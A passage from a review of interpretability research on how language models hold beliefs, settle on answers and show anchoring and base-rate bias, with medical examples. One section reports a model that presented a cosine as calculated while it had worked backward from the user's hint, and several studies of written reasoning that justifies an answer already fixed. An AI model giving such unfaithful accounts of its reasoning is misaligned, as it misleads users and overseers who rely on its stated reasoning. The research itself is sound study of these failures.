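*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) compared the decoded beliefs of full language models with correct posteriors. The task was recommending flights, not diagnosing patients. The assistant can't see the user's fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's choices are evidence about these preferences, so Bayes'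 rule gives the correct belief after every round. An ideal assistant uses that belief to recommend the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

The researchers compared the original Gemma 2 9B with two trained versions, all prepared by Qiu and colleagues for an earlier project. The Bayes-trained model had learned to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the answer-trained model had learned from the flights that users preferred. Training on the right answers is more usual, but it teaches the model answers that nobody could have worked out from the evidence so far. Even the ideal assistant picked the user's preferred flight only 81% of the time in the last round.

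Tsvilodub and colleagues set out four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker:

1. It acts as Bayes' rule would recommend.
2. Its activations represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Those beliefs affect what it does.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice in the correct way.

These are the main results for the two fine-tuned models:

| | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
|---|---|---|
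| Recommended the same flight as the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Error in the decoded prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error in the decoded posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between decoded and correct updates | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Responded correctly to an implanted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement with the ideal assistant when a formula chose flights from the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The first row concerns behaviour. The original model performed at about chance (33%). Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either fine-tuned model, as Bayes' rule requires. But the answer-trained model's answers still differed from the ideal assistant's in 31% of cases, so passing this order test is not enough to show that a model follows Bayes' rule.

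When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. When the answer-trained model disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%. The Bayes-trained model's mistakes therefore tended to be smaller, as one would expect from a model with roughly the right beliefs.

#### Reading the prior, the update and the posterior

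For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations in the last round to decode the prior, which was the correct belief after four rounds, and the posterior, which was the belief after the fifth. For each flight feature, such as price, a probe predicted the probability of each of five preferences, from strong dislike to strong liking. The errors in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences, where zero is a perfect match. A uniform guess at the prior would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The decoded priors were much better than that, but well short of perfect.

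The researchers subtracted the activations after the third round from those after the fourth to find the effect of a single piece of evidence. They then trained a probe to predict from this difference how far the correct belief had moved. That shift is an indirect stand-in for the likelihood because its size also depends on the prior.

Probes could recover all three quantities starting at about layer 15 of 42 in the fine-tuned models, but they recovered almost nothing from the original model given the same conversations. This reduces the doubt raised about Gao and colleagues' result, because a probe that could compute the beliefs from the flights and choices in the text should have succeeded on the original model too. Some doubt remains, since fine-tuning may have made that information easier for a probe to combine.

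#### Why better beliefs did not go with better choices

In one regression, the error in the decoded prior explained only 2% of the variation in how far the models' choice probabilities differed from the ideal assistant's, although one would expect the models to differ most where their decoded beliefs were worst. The researchers also trained probes to predict the choice itself, and in another regression the error in that decoded choice explained 46%.

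The beliefs may still have affected the choices. A surgeon who operates whenever appendicitis is more likely than not will operate whether she puts the probability at 60% or 95%, so a large error in belief can leave the decision unchanged, while a tiny error near 50% can reverse it. Similarly, Tsvilodub and colleagues note that when the three flights in their data are almost equally good, a model can easily choose differently from the ideal assistant even if its beliefs are right. If auditors judged a decoded belief by how well it predicted the final diagnosis, they could therefore reject a belief that the model used.

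#### Implanting a belief

To test the third requirement, the researchers altered the model's activations. For each flight feature, they averaged the activations from 500 training examples in which the correct belief was most extreme, for instance that the user strongly prefers cheap flights. During new conversations, they replaced the model's activations with an equal mix of the original activations and this average. If the model used its beliefs, it should switch to the flight the ideal assistant would recommend under the implanted belief, and keep its recommendation when the ideal assistant would not switch. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%, because it would be right only in the cases that called for no change.

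The Bayes-trained model scored 77% and the answer-trained model 52%. Random vectors of the same size barely affected the answers. The intervention worked only when it covered eight layers and 33 tokens, and editing a single layer and token had no effect. It also stopped working in the upper layers, even though probes could still read the belief there. Researchers who patched one position, or only the upper layers, could wrongly conclude that the belief didn't matter. The answer-trained model's low score should also be interpreted with caution, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model.

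The researchers also swapped the models' beliefs. Implanting the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised the answer-trained model's score from 52% to 61%, while the reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. So the Bayes-trained model had more useful beliefs and was also better at using them.

#### From beliefs to a choice

To test the fourth requirement, the researchers used the ideal assistant's formula to calculate which flight each model's decoded beliefs implied. Replacing the model's own choice with this one raised agreement with the ideal assistant from 69% to 78% for the answer-trained model, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model. The answer-trained model's activations apparently contained information that would have improved its recommendations, but the model didn't fully use it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a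 model holds a correct weighting it doesn't use, which is hard to establish in diagnosis.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model met the first two requirements and partly met the others. The answer-trained model met only the first two, and the original model met none. Tests on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave broadly similar results.

The experiment shows that researchers can check a language model's internal probabilities against the correct ones, but it gives less reason to expect such probabilities in a medical model. They appeared only after training on this task, which has a small set of possible preferences and an exact solution. A medical model is trained on a lot of text about diseases, which might help, but most of its training rewards naming the correct answer, as the answer-trained model's training did.

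### Medical concepts without medical weights

Research on medical models has mostly asked where they represent medical concepts. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) mapped five open models with up to 120 billion parameters. It examined how activations for related prompts cluster, which layers' weights most affect the output, and what happens when a layer is removed or activations are patched in from another prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, these methods located medical concepts mainly in the first half of the network. They placed a patient's age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and diseases in layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37.

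These maps can suggest where to put a probe, but a linear probe works best when a quantity changes steadily along one direction, and the maps did not always show that. In some layers of Llama, age followed a curve, with a jump between 17 and 18. Descriptions of advancing disease sometimes formed a loop, so that a late stage of Parkinson's disease lay closer to perfect health than an earlier stage did. The method used to flatten thousands of dimensions into two can distort distances, which may partly explain the loops. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model represents the probability of a disease along a straight line.

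Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested whether medical concepts affect a model's answers. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had labelled with diagnoses. They grouped the diagnoses into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and looked for matching features in 11 open models. For a typical chapter, the best single feature had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

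The features responded to more than disease names. When the researchers replaced a full summary with the bare name of a diagnosis, only two or three of the ten best features for its chapter remained active. Adding the correct chapter's direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base raised that chapter's average probability from 37.6% to 44.4%, more than random directions did. The effect was much smaller in most of the Gemma models, and in two of them the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

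As in the flight experiment, being able to read a concept from a layer did not mean that changing it there would affect the answer. Probes identified the chapter almost equally well at most depths of Qwen3-8B-Base, but steering moved the answer more than ten times as far at some of those depths as at others.

A chapter is too broad to be an entry in a differential. Heart failure and pulmonary embolism, the two conditions in the study of triage notes by Ly and colleagues, both belong to the circulatory chapter, so a model could miss the embolism completely and still represent the chapter just as strongly. Discharge summaries are also written after doctors have reached a diagnosis and usually state it, so a model that reads one has little uncertainty left to represent.

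*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined competing diagnoses, though only in a few cases, in Gemma 2 2B before and after medical training. In one case, the patient had fever, weight loss and thrush, and the correct answer was HIV. Before the training, the attribution graph linked these symptoms directly to HIV, but a false chain from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis contributed more to the answer. After the training, the model reached HIV by a sounder path through immune deficiency.

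The strength of a path is closer to a weight than a list of active features is, because it measures how much the evidence adds to each diagnosis. But it measures a contribution to the model's next word, not a probability, so it has the same problem as output probabilities. When the researchers applied transcoders from the original model to the medically trained one, the reconstructed model hardly ever predicted the same next word as the real one. Someone who audits a medical model with tools built for the general-purpose model it came from may therefore be describing a computation that the medical model no longer performs. Adapting the transcoders took 0.2 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about 210 hours to train them from scratch.

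None of these medical studies compares decoded probabilities for a patient's possible diagnoses with a reference posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues had a reference posterior, but their study did not involve patients. Gao and colleagues could check their estimates for patients only against whether each one turned out to have the disease.

Final diagnoses are much easier to collect than reference posteriors, but training a probe on them can hide the bias it is meant to find. The probe can learn to use a stated base rate that the model itself ignores, which would make the decoded belief look free of base-rate neglect.

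## When does a model settle on a diagnosis, and can its activations show it?

A belief decoded once, at the end of a case, can't show whether the model weighed every finding or settled on an answer halfway through. To find out, a researcher has to take readings along the way and look for the commitment point, the point in the text after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. If a(t) is the preferred answer at point t and the text ends at T, then:

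commitment point = the earliest t for which a(s) = a(T) at every s from t to T

In the same two clinics, a positive test result is now followed by an equally accurate negative one. A judge prefers the answer "disease" whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

| Judge | Before the tests | After the positive result | After the negative result | Commitment point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly, 20% clinic | 20% | 69% | 20% | Negative result |
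| Anchors on the first result, 20% clinic | 20% | 69% | 43% | Negative result |
| Closes early, 20% clinic | 20% | 69% | 69% | Positive result |
| Weighs everything correctly, 2% clinic | 2% | 16% | 2% | Before the tests |

The last two judges both settle before the negative result, but only one is wrong. In the 2% clinic, the disease was never the more likely answer, so the judge had no reason to change its diagnosis. The anchored judge has the same commitment point as the correct one, even though it gives the disease more than twice the correct probability. A commitment point can therefore reveal premature closure, but not anchoring that is too weak to change the preferred answer.

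### Two clocks

A model can settle on a diagnosis while it reads the case or while it writes its reasoning. Only settling during reading bears directly on whether the model ignored late findings. In most tests the model receives the whole case before it writes anything, so an answer that is already fixed when the reasoning begins may still take every finding into account.

The second clock matters for judging whether to trust the written reasoning. If the model settled on its answer before writing, the text may justify that answer rather than record how the model reached it. Most of the 2026 research on early commitment uses this clock, and most of it tests models on puzzles and exam questions rather than patient cases.

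### Settling before the answer appears

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most exact definition of when a model settles on an answer. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, fill in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. After each token, they used the model's output probabilities to calculate how much more likely it was to finish with "yes" than with "no". They counted the model as committed once it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88%, provided it did not switch before writing that answer.

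In three versions of this task, the model committed to an answer an average of 17 to 20 tokens before it stated the verdict, in responses of 41 to 54 tokens. This lead was 31 tokens when the task was to compare two sums. In a stricter rerun, the lead was only 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. The template's fourth line already gives whether the sum is even, so a short lead may be little more than the gap between that line and the verdict.

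The model got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong, and it had committed to eight of those wrong answers before writing them. A strong preference did not necessarily mean that the model had committed. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped the model once its preference was strong and had held for three tokens. On the even-number tasks, the answer it preferred at that point matched its eventual answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance. A commitment point can be identified with certainty only in hindsight, although rules tuned to each task did much better.

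When there are more than two possible answers, the researcher also has to decide what counts as settling on one. Zhang and colleagues list three options: the top answer stops changing, its lead over the runner-up is large enough, or the probabilities are concentrated on a few answers. For a differential diagnosis, these criteria could give quite different commitment points.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied longer reasoning about mathematics, logic and science. They cut the text off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. The researchers left out questions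 that a model could answer correctly with no reasoning, so these figures exclude the earliest commitments.

The reasoning before the jump did affect the answer. On competition mathematics, when Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little uneven because in the second case the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning. In many of the texts, the model had been confident of a different answer before the jump, so it had not simply kept its first answer.

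#### Forcing an answer, or letting the model finish

The point at which a model commits to an answer depends on how researchers ask for it. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026), Qwen3-32B was given the first tenth of its own reasoning on each mathematics problem and continued freely eight times. On 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. When the researchers forced an immediate answer from the same text, the model was correct on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, it gave 50 when forced and the correct answer, −50, in all eight free continuations.

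By the free-continuation measure, models wrote 52% to 88% of their reasoning after the answer was recoverable. But a model that continues freely can still work out the answer, so this measure tends to place the commitment point too early. A model that reliably solves such problems would pass the test before writing any reasoning. Wang and Zhu therefore call their measure behavioural and make no claim about internal states. Forcing an answer can place the commitment point too late, because it can interrupt a calculation and return a half-finished result.

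### Looking for the choice in the activations

The commitment points described so far come from output probabilities or sampled answers. To test whether activations also contain this information, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on them to predict the yes-or-no score. The probe's predictions correlated with the true score at 0.93 to 0.96 when the prompt format stayed the same, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 on a reworded prompt that was not used in training. A probe trained on one hospital's style of notes could fail on another's for the same reason.

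*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from unfinished reasoning: probes, forced answers, and a second language model that read only the text. On general exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote. Recall questions probably resemble textbook cases like the preeclampsia one, but not cases with conflicting findings.

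Simple linear probes performed near chance in this experiment, but attention probes worked. These learn which tokens to rely on and combine those tokens' activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did succeed with linear probes on five smaller models. The probes predicted a model's answers to yes-or-no questions from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most.

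The two results are compatible. Cox and colleagues always read activations at the same position, whereas a probe in *Reasoning Theater* had to work at any point in a long text, where no single token reliably holds the answer. Someone who wants a reading after every finding in a case could avoid this problem by putting a fixed marker, such as a line break, after each finding and reading the activations there.

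Predicting a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking, much as a salient symptom can suggest the wrong disease. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses.

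Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. But it also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. In those cases it had detected a leaning that the model later abandoned.

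The oracle's accuracy also depended on Jo's wording. Even with activations taken from the words of the recommendation itself, it named the answer in only 2 of 16 responses when Jo asked what answer the model would give. When Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, it was right in 11 of 16. The samples are small and all come from one question, so this evidence is weaker than that from the probe studies.

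### Reasoning that starts from the answer

Steering can test whether these early signals affect the answer. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, which flipped the model's answer more often than random pushes of the same size did. The written reasoning changed to support the new answer. In one response, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and in others it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, the researchers steered at every token of the reasoning, so the flips don't show that the activations before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

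The effects of steering vary widely across experiments. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models' reasoning often justified the change. In the even-number experiment, steering moved the score slightly but never changed the model's written answer.

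The Anthropic team that traced the preeclampsia case also provides a more natural example. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, by 5. The user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give that answer. Suppressing the features for the hint or for the division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the hint, the model worked its way to the new number. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and ignored the hint.

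The phrase "probably heart failure" in a referral note could work in the same way. The model might read an ambiguous finding as a sign of heart failure because of that phrase, then present the finding as independent support for the diagnosis. This would resemble the distortion that Kostopoulou and colleagues measured in physicians, and the written reasoning would not reveal it. The cosine example shows that a model can reason like this, but not how often it does, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find before they looked.

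### Diagnoses chosen before the reasoning ends

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) provides medical evidence on when a model's written reasoning settles on a diagnosis. The researchers adapted Gemma 4 31B to maternal and child health and gave it 434 cases, with up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning for each. In 94 cases the model failed to produce a usable answer, nearly always because it ran out of tokens. In 75 of those 94, the unfinished text contained an explicit choice, such as "let's go with" followed by a diagnosis. When the researchers made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. At an earlier stage of training, the diagnoses matched in 58 out of 75.

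The search took the last diagnosis the model had chosen, often after thousands of tokens, so the matches don't show that the model settled early. A second, more informative analysis found 91 cases in which the model explicitly chose the same diagnosis twice, typically making the second choice after about 1,270 tokens. The model gave that diagnosis as its final answer in 84 of them.

Stopping at the second choice would still have lowered accuracy slightly. The cases came in 217 pairs with similar presentations but different diagnoses. The model got both cases right in 122 pairs when the researchers used the second choice in the text, and in 129 when they used the last. In one case, the model continued and correctly changed juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In another, it lost credit by shortening a haemorrhage "due to coagulopathy", a clotting disorder, to haemorrhage alone.

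*MamaReason* also shows that text can easily mislead someone looking for a fixed idea, because models often repeat a diagnosis even when they finish normally. In 338 of the 340 cases that the model finished normally, it named its diagnosis at least twice near the end of its reasoning. Repeated explicit choices were much rarer in those cases (15 of 340) than in the unfinished ones (35 of 75).

Adewuyi and colleagues used only the text, so the activations might have revealed the choice earlier. The model also had the full case from the start, so the results don't show whether it neglected the later findings.

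### Settling while the case is still arriving

The best medical evidence for the first clock comes from the experiment by Feng and colleagues in which models could answer or wait after each finding. The researchers also measured how likely the model was to write each of the ten candidate diagnoses. They did this in a copy of the conversation, so the measurement could not influence what the model did next.

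Willingness to submit and the probabilities over the diagnoses often came apart. These are the results for four of the models at the moment they submitted:

| | Average probability of the correct diagnosis, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.9% | 16.2% |

When a model waited until the evidence was sufficient, it gave the correct diagnosis an average of 70% to 86% of the time. So the models could usually use the evidence once they had it, but often answered before then. The cases in which a model waited may also have been easier for it. Claude Opus 4.8 often had the opposite problem and never submitted a diagnosis in 59.8% of cases, even though every case ended with enough evidence to identify one.

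The moment a model submits a diagnosis is therefore a poor proxy for its commitment point. A model may submit a diagnosis that the next finding would have changed, or keep waiting long after its preferred diagnosis has stopped changing. The shuffling test also suggested this, because the order of findings seemed to affect mainly whether and when a model answered.

Feng and colleagues also tested misleading evidence. In 318 cases, they added a finding that supported a particular wrong diagnosis either weakly or strongly. When they added it early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one, and the wrong diagnosis was still more probable after all the original findings had arrived.

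A finding that favours a diagnosis should go on favouring it, so some lasting effect is correct, even though this looks like anchoring. Only a reference posterior could show how large that effect should be. Another check is to add the same finding early in one run and late in another, and see whether the final probabilities match.

Strong misleading findings also shifted the probabilities when they came after the evidence was sufficient. The researchers defined sufficient evidence as evidence that rules out the other nine diagnoses, so this shift was a mistake. In a clinic, though, findings seldom rule a disease out completely, so a small shift might be reasonable.

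All of these probabilities come from the model's output, as in the triage study, and neither study used activations. The nearest equivalent with probes is the flight-recommendation experiment, in which researchers decoded the model's beliefs before and after a new piece of evidence.

### When it is right to settle early

The main objection to treating early commitment as a bias is that early evidence is sometimes decisive. If the fifth of 26 findings identifies the disease, a model that settles on that diagnosis then has not made an error. A doctor may also be right to act before the diagnosis is certain, when the remaining doubt wouldn't change the treatment or waiting would be dangerous.

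Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection. They marked the point in each case when the evidence became sufficient, and showed that waiting until then raised accuracy. Their test also had no penalty for waiting, so answering sooner had no advantage.

But the marker identifies only the point at which the last rival diagnosis is eliminated, not how probable each diagnosis was before then. A model that assigns the correct diagnosis a 95% probability and submits it one finding early is counted as premature, just like a model that guesses after the first line. A reference posterior would distinguish the two by giving the probability of each diagnosis at the point where the model answered.

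Where no reference posterior is available, a tester can use two versions of a case with the same opening and different endings. Suppose the first test in the 20% clinic is positive. A negative second test lowers the probability of disease from 69% to 20%, while a positive one raises it to about 95%. A model that settles on "disease" after the first test has the same commitment point in both versions but is wrong only when the second test is negative, so cases with two positive results would not expose the error.

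## Can anchoring be traced to pathways inside a model?

A commitment point shows when a model settled on an answer, but not what in the prompt led to that answer. Researchers can look for the cause by tracing an anchor's effect through the network, from the anchoring words to the answer they change. The most detailed work uses general-knowledge questions and irrelevant numbers, so any effect of the anchor is an error. The medical studies instead trace the effect of a misleading hint or of a patient's sex or race.

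### From a slot machine to an answer

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses 100 estimation questions from a dataset of human anchoring experiments, each with a correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The researchers made each question multiple-choice, with nine options that included the correct answer and both anchors. Before the question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on the anchor. A control prompt replaced the number in that sentence with a string of Xs of the same token length.

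The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. All four models' estimates moved towards the anchors on average. The high anchor raised the tuned Qwen model's average estimate by 20% of the range of options, but the tuned Llama model's by only 2%.

To trace the effect, the researchers needed one number per prompt. They used the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

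m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

The measure m is the logarithm of the odds of the correct option against the anchor's option. The high anchor lowered m by an average of 2.29 in the base Qwen model, which divides those odds by about ten. The low anchor lowered m by 0.12 in the base Llama model, which reduces them by about 10%.

Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the connections through which one node's output reaches another. They looked for the parts that carry the anchor's effect as follows:

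1. Run the anchored prompt and its control, and record how much the activations differ at each node or edge.
2. Calculate how sensitive m is to a small change in each of those activations.
3. Multiply the two. A high score means that the number changes the activation and that the activation affects the answer. This estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for every edge.
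4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes or edges as a candidate circuit.
5. Run the control prompt, leave the circuit's activations alone, and replace all the others with activations from the anchored prompt.

If the circuit carries the anchor's effect, protecting it should keep m near its control value:

recovery = (m with the circuit protected − m with nothing protected) ÷ (m in the control run − m with nothing protected)

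The sensitivity in step 2 can change between the two prompts, so a more careful method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points along the way. The researchers measured recovery for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and took the area under the curve. The table gives the lowest and highest areas across the four models and two anchors:

| | Area under the recovery curve |
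|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.361–0.671 |
| Nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.602–0.714 |
| Edges | 0.840–0.958 |
| Edges, with integrated gradients | 0.915–0.971 |
| Random edges | 0.250–0.328 |

Edges did better partly because they are a finer unit. Keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing connections, whether or not the anchor affects them. Still, the gap suggests that anchoring depends on particular connections rather than on a few "biased" components.

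### What a recovery score establishes

An area of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean near-complete success with a small circuit, because the measure is generous. The researchers tested circuits with 50% and 100% of the edges but none in between. A random circuit that recovers nothing at 50% must still recover everything at 100%, and the line between those two points alone adds 0.25 to the area. A circuit that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would score 0.925.

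Recovery with only 5% of the edges is more informative. The table compares circuits from three sources: the same model and anchor, the same model with the opposite anchor, and the other version of the model (base or tuned) with the same anchor. Values above 1 mean that m overshot its control value.

| Model and anchor tested | Same model and anchor | Opposite anchor | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
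| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random edges recovered almost none of the effect at this size, so the circuits do reflect real structure in the model. The circuits for low and high anchors were largely interchangeable. They shared about two-thirds of their edges, and the areas under their curves stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 when the researchers swapped them. The tuned Qwen model was an exception at 5%, where one swap badly overshot the effect and the other recovered less than half of it.

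Instruction tuning disrupted the small circuits more, especially for low anchors. The tuned Qwen model's circuit recovered only 29% of the effect in the base model, although the two models' circuits shared almost as many edges as the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits did. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anyone who corrects anchoring inside a model may need to recheck the correction after further training. Medical models are often general models with further training, so a circuit found in the general model may not carry over to the medical one.

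A high recovery score shows that the chosen edges carry most of the number's effect on m, but it doesn't show what they compute. They might nudge the model's estimate towards the anchor, as anchoring does in people. Or they might match the number in the slot-machine sentence to the option that contains the same number. Matching would also explain why low and high anchors share a pathway, and it would move the average estimate towards the anchor, because the anchors lie at or near the ends of the range. A researcher could separate the two explanations by leaving the anchor out of the options and checking whether the options closest to it still become more likely.

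*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation. It found that models give a higher probability to any token already in the prompt, even a random one. When the word "Promotion" came before a question about the colour of a mango, the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". Such probabilities typically started between 0.001% and 0.1% and could rise 10- to 100-fold. Switching off 3% to 10% of the attention heads removed most of the effect. In a medical test, the words "heart failure" in a triage note could therefore make "heart failure" a more likely answer even if the model made no judgement about the patient. A control prompt that mentions a neighbour's heart failure would show how much the words alone contribute.

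The exact circuit may also depend on the sample of questions. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), edge attribution with integrated gradients finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source, and different sentence templates activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of the instability to the final step, which either keeps or drops each edge and so turns small fluctuations in scores into differences in structure. This makes the two-thirds overlap between the low and high circuits hard to interpret, since two circuits for the same anchor might overlap no more than that if researchers found them with different questions.

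### Shallow layers or deep ones?

An earlier study, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), placed anchoring in a model's shallow layers. Most of the anchors came from a comparison. For example, the researchers asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. They judged that 22% to 61% of the questions produced anchoring, depending on the model.

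They then traced ten of these questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each prompt normally and again with random noise added to key tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Finally, they restored one token's original activations at one layer of the noisy run and measured how much closer the model's output came to normal. Restoring the anchor's tokens helped only before the middle layers, and generally no more than restoring the subject's tokens did.

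Huang and colleagues traced only a Llama model. Owusu and colleagues tested the same model and also found that the edges that mattered most were in the earlier layers, with a sharp drop after the middle. In the Qwen models, however, they found that anchoring depends mainly on middle-to-late layers, so "shallow" isn't a general description of anchoring.

The noise experiment shows when information leaves the anchor's tokens, while the circuit method also covers what happens to it afterwards. Attention can copy the anchor's information to later tokens. After that, restoring the anchor's own tokens will have little effect, even if the copy changes the answer. Because the noise damaged the question as well as the anchor, some of the recovery reflects normal processing of the question.

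In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models against several groups of biases. The group that included anchoring and base-rate neglect required strong steering in early layers, which lowered the Qwen model's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points. To find the steering directions, the researchers compared prompts that told the model to trust a rule of thumb with prompts that told it to doubt the rule. Probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 97.8% accuracy, but they may have detected the instruction rather than a biased judgement.

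### When behaviour and attribution disagree

A simpler way to trace an anchor is to measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer, without looking inside the model. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this for six small, older models. Each prompt had four parts, one of which was the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran each model with every combination of parts to calculate the anchor's average contribution to the log probability of each answer from 0% to 100%.

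High anchors usually raised the models' estimates, but they didn't always contribute more than low anchors. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates often rose while the anchor's contribution fell.

A model's average estimate can move towards an anchor even as the anchor's measured contribution falls. Suppose a model can answer 20 or 60. After a low anchor, it gives each answer a probability of 0.04, and the rest goes to other text. After a high anchor, it gives 0.01 to the answer 20 and 0.03 to the answer 60. Counting only these two answers, its average estimate rises from 40 to 50, towards the anchor. But both answers have become less probable, so the anchor's measured contribution falls.

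The divergence therefore shows that an auditor can't use a total contribution score in place of the shift between answers, though it doesn't show that the anchoring was unreal or that its cause lay elsewhere. Owusu and colleagues avoided this problem with a measure that compares two answers directly, and they checked it against the change in the models' estimates. The correlation ranged from 0.75 down to 0.18, with the lowest value for the tuned Llama model with high anchors, so even their circuits don't account for every way the anchor changed the answers.

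### A wrong hint in a medical model

The nearest medical equivalent concerns hints from the user. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, tested the medical model MedGemma-27B on the BiasMedQA questions. They told the model in one sentence that most of its colleagues believed a wrong answer was correct. This changed its answer from the correct option to the suggested one on 135 questions, or 10.6%.

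For each of those questions, the researchers subtracted the activations without the hint from the activations with it. They first used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features behind the change. Switching off the features with the largest differences corrected none of the 135 answers.

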